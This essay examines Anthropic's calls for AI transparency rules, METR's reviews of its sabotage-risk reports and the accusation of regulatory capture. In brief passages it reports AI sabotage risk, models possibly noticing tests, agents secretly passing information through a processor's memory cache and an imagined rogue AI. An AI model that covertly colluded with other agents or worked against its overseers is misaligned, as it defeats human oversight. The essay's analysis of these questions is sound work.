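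Clark expected some kind of crisis, and he pointed out that a public crisis lets politicians do things they would not otherwise dare to. He wanted transparency rules in place before then, shaped by what ordinary people worry about. He argued that people worried about jobs should force AI companies to share economic data. Those worried about mental health and children should force the companies to monitor their platforms for harm and publish what they find, and those worried about misaligned AI should force the companies to publish details about misalignment.

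Misalignment is the hardest of the three for an outsider to investigate. Someone who has read that AI systems lie to people may want to know whether Claude might secretly work against its users or its makers. Useful information would include how often it does so in tests, whether it can tell when it is being tested, what safeguards would catch it, and whether anyone independent has checked the company's reasoning.

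Some of this is now public. Three weeks after the speech, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and had shown METR an unredacted draft. Anthropic wrote a similar report on Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) found in March that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of another Anthropic risk report, on AI that automates research. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

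The worried reader can therefore find out what Anthropic concluded and whether a competent outsider was persuaded. That is a gain, and METR's willingness to publish a bad review makes its good ones more credible. But the reader cannot check the redacted evidence, and Anthropic did much of this voluntarily. California's SB 53 now requires part of it, though not all of that part becomes public. By June 2026, Amodei also saw the limits of this approach, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that transparency laws and data on jobs "are not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible.

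Clark wanted insiders to tell far more people what worries them, but also to spend less time persuading people of their particular fears, such as self-improving AI or biological weapons, and more time hearing about other people's. These aims are in tension, but an insider can reconcile them by stating a worry once, asking for a response and not arguing further. In practice, however, whoever speaks first influences what the other person worries about.

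Experiments suggest that this influence is real but limited. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout. So warnings like Clark's probably do not crowd out other concerns. If he listens, though, he will mostly hear about problems other than the ones he fears. A headline is a weaker stimulus than a company's cofounder confessing to fear, so a speech like his could have a different effect.

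### Candour a year later

Clark's biggest platform since the speech was the IMF lecture he gave in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 to economists, bankers and policymakers. He told them that the singularity had begun, meaning that science and technology were starting to advance faster than people could follow. He said this would bring "great wealth and potentially great peril", and that he would concentrate on the benefits. He described billions of virtual scientists working under human direction, and an economic model in which American GDP reached $44 trillion by 2030.

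Clark had asked insiders to tell the wider world what worries them, but he told the bankers much more about growth than about his fears. He did warn them that people could lose control of AI if companies let it do AI research with too little oversight, and he called for "unusual and serious rules" and slower development. In the newsletter, he wrote of being clear about his "own culpability" and promised to discuss the risks in coming issues. The next three issues contain no such essay, only short items on risk. One describes AI agents that passed secrets to each other through a processor's memory cache. In another, in *Import AI 480*, Clark imagined a rogue AI paying people to wear sensor gloves so that it could learn from their hands.

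Anthropic's conduct is a harder test because its candour has a commercial cost. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable for a company that thinks AI is moving too fast, but a company protecting its trade secrets would want the same thing. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted.

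A smaller discrepancy is more awkward for Anthropic. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but also thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public statement was probably defensible on the numbers, but it left out the uncertainty, which Clark's idea of appropriate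 fear most depends on.

Speaking openly can also be risky for employees. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

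## The charge of regulatory capture and fearmongering

On 14 October 2025, Sacks replied on X to a post by Clark about the speech, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and calling it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Bloomberg reported the accusation the same day (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

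In a conciliatory reply, Clark wrote that working with startups had persuaded Anthropic that simple rules would help the whole industry, as long as a threshold protected small firms. He wanted a federal standard, which he compared to the labels on food and medicine, and warned that without one there might be a restrictive reaction like the one that hit nuclear power. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he also told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects.

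Krishnan made a broader complaint that week, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. He thought AI safety organisations did good technical work but filtered the evidence and mostly hired people who agreed with each other. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10%, and why Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and similar groups paid for most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Mowshowitz accepted this as a fair challenge to forecasts and advocacy. He replied that almost nobody else would pay for the forecasts, and that Open Philanthropy had also given $863,143 to Narayanan, one of the sceptics Krishnan wanted safety groups to consult. Krishnan's complaint suggests how honest people might come to overstate a danger, but it doesn't show that Anthropic gains from regulation.

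Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, and said the company had chosen to portray itself "as a foe of the Trump administration" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". The investor Reid Hoffman then defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", though his firm, Greylock, has invested in it.

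On 21 October, Amodei (2025) replied for the company in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic had opposed only one provision of Trump's budget bill, the moratorium on state AI laws. He listed its work for the government, including a $200 million defence agreement, and denied that its models were politically biased. Sacks had also accused the company of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. The quarrel continued, and in December Amodei met officials and senators in Washington to repair relations, as Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*.

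### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its standard form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A government can do things for firms that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors, hampering substitutes and fixing prices. The firms win because each stands to gain a lot and lobbies hard, while millions of customers each lose too little to lobby against them. A common example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines. It approved no new trunk carrier in 40 years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026).

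On this theory, who gains from a rule matters and the firm's beliefs do not. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, added in 1983 that sincere and self-interested groups often support the same rule. His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the legal shops were shut. Anthropic could likewise believe in a rule and make money from it.

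Sacks makes four claims in his two sentences: that Anthropic does not believe its warnings or overstates them, that its preferred rules would burden its rivals more than itself, that it is the main cause of state AI bills, and that those bills harm startups. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### Whether Anthropic believes its warnings

People who know Anthropic tend to think its fears are sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and attributed the dispute to a real philosophical disagreement about the technology. He adds that even Shapira, a critic of the company, thinks its employees are genuinely worried. In the reactions that Mowshowitz collected, Roon, who works for Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called the sincerity obvious, and the AI risk researcher Seán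 Ó hÉigeartaigh said that nobody would publish something that sounds so strange to ordinary people without believing it.

Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI years before he had a company to protect, which makes it hard to see why he would have invented them for that purpose. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) found that in October 2013 Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he did not work in technology. His post with Clark about the boat race dates from 2016. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried on a podcast about how to get competing AI organisations to cooperate.

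Alexander also argues that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both now campaign on the subject. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and is not worried. So the companies did not make up the concern, though experts still disagree about how justified it is.

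Whether Anthropic overstates the danger is harder to judge. Clark's line about a model coming to life went beyond his evidence. But METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's public figure for how much AI was speeding up its research leaned towards understatement, and a company trying to frighten people would hardly have chosen the lower number. The accusation that the warnings are fake is therefore very weak, though Clark's language gives some support to the charge of exaggeration.

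Anthropic could still be seeking favourable rules. Alexander treats the regulatory capture story as plainly false, but his evidence about dates and outsiders mainly rules out a deliberate plot, and Yandle's theory does not depend on one.

### Who would bear the cost

When safety rules favour big companies, it is usually because of the cost of compliance. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg admitting this in 2018. He said that a company like Facebook has the resources to follow more rules, but that this might be harder "for a smaller company getting started".

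SB 53 is supposed to prevent that with thresholds of 10^26 operations for any duties and $500 million in revenue for the heavier ones. Anthropic published its own proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), in July 2025, two months before the legislature passed the bill. The proposal gave no figure for computing power, but suggested annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year, as examples of where to draw the line. Anthropic's June 2026 framework set the computing threshold at 10^25 operations and also required either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending (Anthropic, 2026).

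The table applies all three to two invented companies and the real ones.

| Company | SB 53 | Anthropic's 2025 examples | Anthropic's 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $20 million in revenue that adapts other companies' models | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Newcomer with $50 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Basic transparency and incident reports, but no fines | Full duties | Full duties |
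| Large rival, such as OpenAI or Google | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| Anthropic | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

Ordinary startups are exempt everywhere. SB 53 appears not to cover a startup even if it fine-tunes a very large open model, because the definition in AGORA's copy of the statute counts the computing power that the developer itself has used. Compared with SB 53, Anthropic's proposals would most affect well-funded newcomers that have not yet earned much. Such a newcomer is a potential competitor, but a firm that spends $1.5 billion a year on research is not small.

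Amodei says Anthropic supported SB 53's exemption and proposed an early version of it. Anthropic's published example set a stricter cutoff of $100 million in revenue, so a frontier developer with $200 million would have had full duties under it but not under California's law. The company had asked startups for their views on the cutoff, and by 2026 it had adopted $500 million.

Among companies above the threshold, larger ones would still spend a smaller share of their revenue on compliance. If complying with SB 53 costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, about 0.07% for one earning $7 billion, which was Anthropic's annual rate in October 2025, and far less for Google. By this measure SB 53 favours Google over Anthropic. Anthropic's advantage is that it already published most of what the law requires. A large competitor that published less would have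 more to change, and would also lose whatever it had gained by withholding the information.

For SB 53, the second claim is mostly wrong. It is more plausible for the 2026 framework, which proposes outside evaluators, a security programme and some legal power to block dangerous models. Under one option, a federal agency could stop a company from releasing further models and, in extreme cases, make it restrict access to models already in use. A developer that had published its model's weights could not obey an order to restrict access, because anyone might have a copy. Such a rule would favour companies that keep their weights private, as Anthropic does. To limit abuse, the framework proposes that the agency treat all developers alike and that courts review its decisions. But Stigler expected firms to capture regulators that have power over who may release a product.

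### State bills and startups

The claim that Anthropic is chiefly responsible for state AI bills does not fit its record up to October 2025. When California debated SB 1047 in 2024, the company demanded substantial changes to weaken it. After winning some, it became mildly positive but did not endorse the bill, according to Mowshowitz. SB 53 is the only state bill he recalls Anthropic endorsing outright. Mowshowitz is sympathetic to the company, but he complains that it did too little for people who wanted strong state laws.

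Clark said Anthropic backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly; after it passed, OpenAI said only that it could "live with it". Anthropic's support may well have helped, but Wiener had been writing AI bills before the company endorsed one.

States also had other reasons to legislate. Polls show that Americans want AI companies to be liable for a wide range of harms, wider than Mowshowitz thinks wise. In the same month as Clark's speech, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to guard against suicidal content and remind minors every three hours that they are not talking to a person. Neither that law nor AB 1064, a stricter child-safety bill he vetoed, had much to do with the catastrophic risks Anthropic campaigns about.

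Sacks has a better case on pre-emption. By lobbying against the moratorium, Anthropic helped keep states free to pass any AI bill, including ones it would dislike, but the ban had so many other opponents that it would probably have failed anyway. In its June 2026 framework, the company went further and argued that Congress should not override state laws on catastrophic risk unless it passes equally strong rules of its own. Krishnan had also accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. He had a point about the national effect of a California law, since most of the leading American laboratories are based there, but Wiener's bill went through an ordinary public process.

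Nobody in the October exchange offered much evidence on whether state bills harm startups. Sacks's post gave no example, though he argues generally that a "patchwork" of state laws slows companies down. Amodei agrees that one federal standard would be better. SB 53 can hardly harm startups, given its thresholds. Mowshowitz reports that Sacks had praised the bill a week earlier as a candidate for a national framework.

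Other bills could do real damage. Mowshowitz thought AB 1064, which did not become law, might have covered ordinary chatbots and perhaps educational software, and held them to a standard no developer could meet. He also accepts that many such laws together could become a serious burden. The claim about harm is therefore plausible for badly written bills but unproven for the whole set.

Amodei answered that damaging startups "makes no sense" for a company that sells to tens of thousands of them. That answer addresses only the startups that are Anthropic's customers because they build on Claude. Startups that train their own models compete with Anthropic, and it could want fewer of them while still gaining from its customers.

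### The accusation in autumn 2026

The charge returned in September 2026, in response to much bigger demands. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade", and Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Hallas (2026) reported in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that Trump largely dismissed the alarm as fearmongering.

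*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". The timing suited Anthropic's campaign, but timing alone is weak evidence. Alexander notes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Coxon also accused the company of "gambling with our lives" when he left, and it seems unlikely that the company would have arranged that.

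His other argument was better. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported that Sacks asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. Part of the answer is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and rivals that agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law. But Sacks was right that a company can do something by itself, as Anthropic proved in November by delaying its next model. The delay also weakened the suspicion that Anthropic only wanted rules to restrain others.

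Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist, argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that "capture" is the wrong word, because big companies do not need to capture rules they fathered. This is close to Stigler's original theory, in which an industry often seeks regulation from the start. Anthropic did propose part of SB 53 and has since drafted a whole federal framework. But companies also have expertise that legislators need, so a company's role in writing a rule is a reason to check it closely, and the way to do that is still to look at who pays for it.

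Critics on the right and left have looked for the motive in Anthropic's finances. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that the company cannot afford to lose an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. In the left-leaning American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI's high spending could be the real reason for a slowdown. They call the two companies' plans with Google for a self-regulatory standards body "cartelization".

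The economic reasoning is sound up to a point. A company pays for a frontier model before it earns anything from it, and cheap competitors make that money harder to recover. If all the leaders agreed to slow down, each could spend less on the next model and keep roughly its present share of the market. SB 53 had no such effect, because it requires companies to publish information and does not limit what they build. The accusation is therefore much stronger against the pacing proposals of 2026 than it was against anything Anthropic supported when Sacks first made it. The proposals could still be right, since a slowdown could protect the leaders' profits and also reduce a real danger. Noah (2026) concludes in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that the government should regulate AI but not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

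Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 gives it a stronger financial interest in AI regulation and in claims about AI's dangers. The company sold about $81 billion of shares ("Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever," Associated Press, 2026). Its new shareholders gain from rules that hold back competitors and lose from rules that hold back Anthropic. They may also gain from frightening claims, since some cynics argue that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone must also be good at office work. But investors can sue a listed company for misleading them, which makes it riskier both to exaggerate dangers and to hide them.

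Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public mission against profit but does not make them give up much profit. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the six-week delay to the next model, so the new shareholders did not prevent it. But a delay that short costs the company fairly little. Support for a rule that cost Anthropic more than it cost its rivals would be better evidence that the company will give up profit for its mission.
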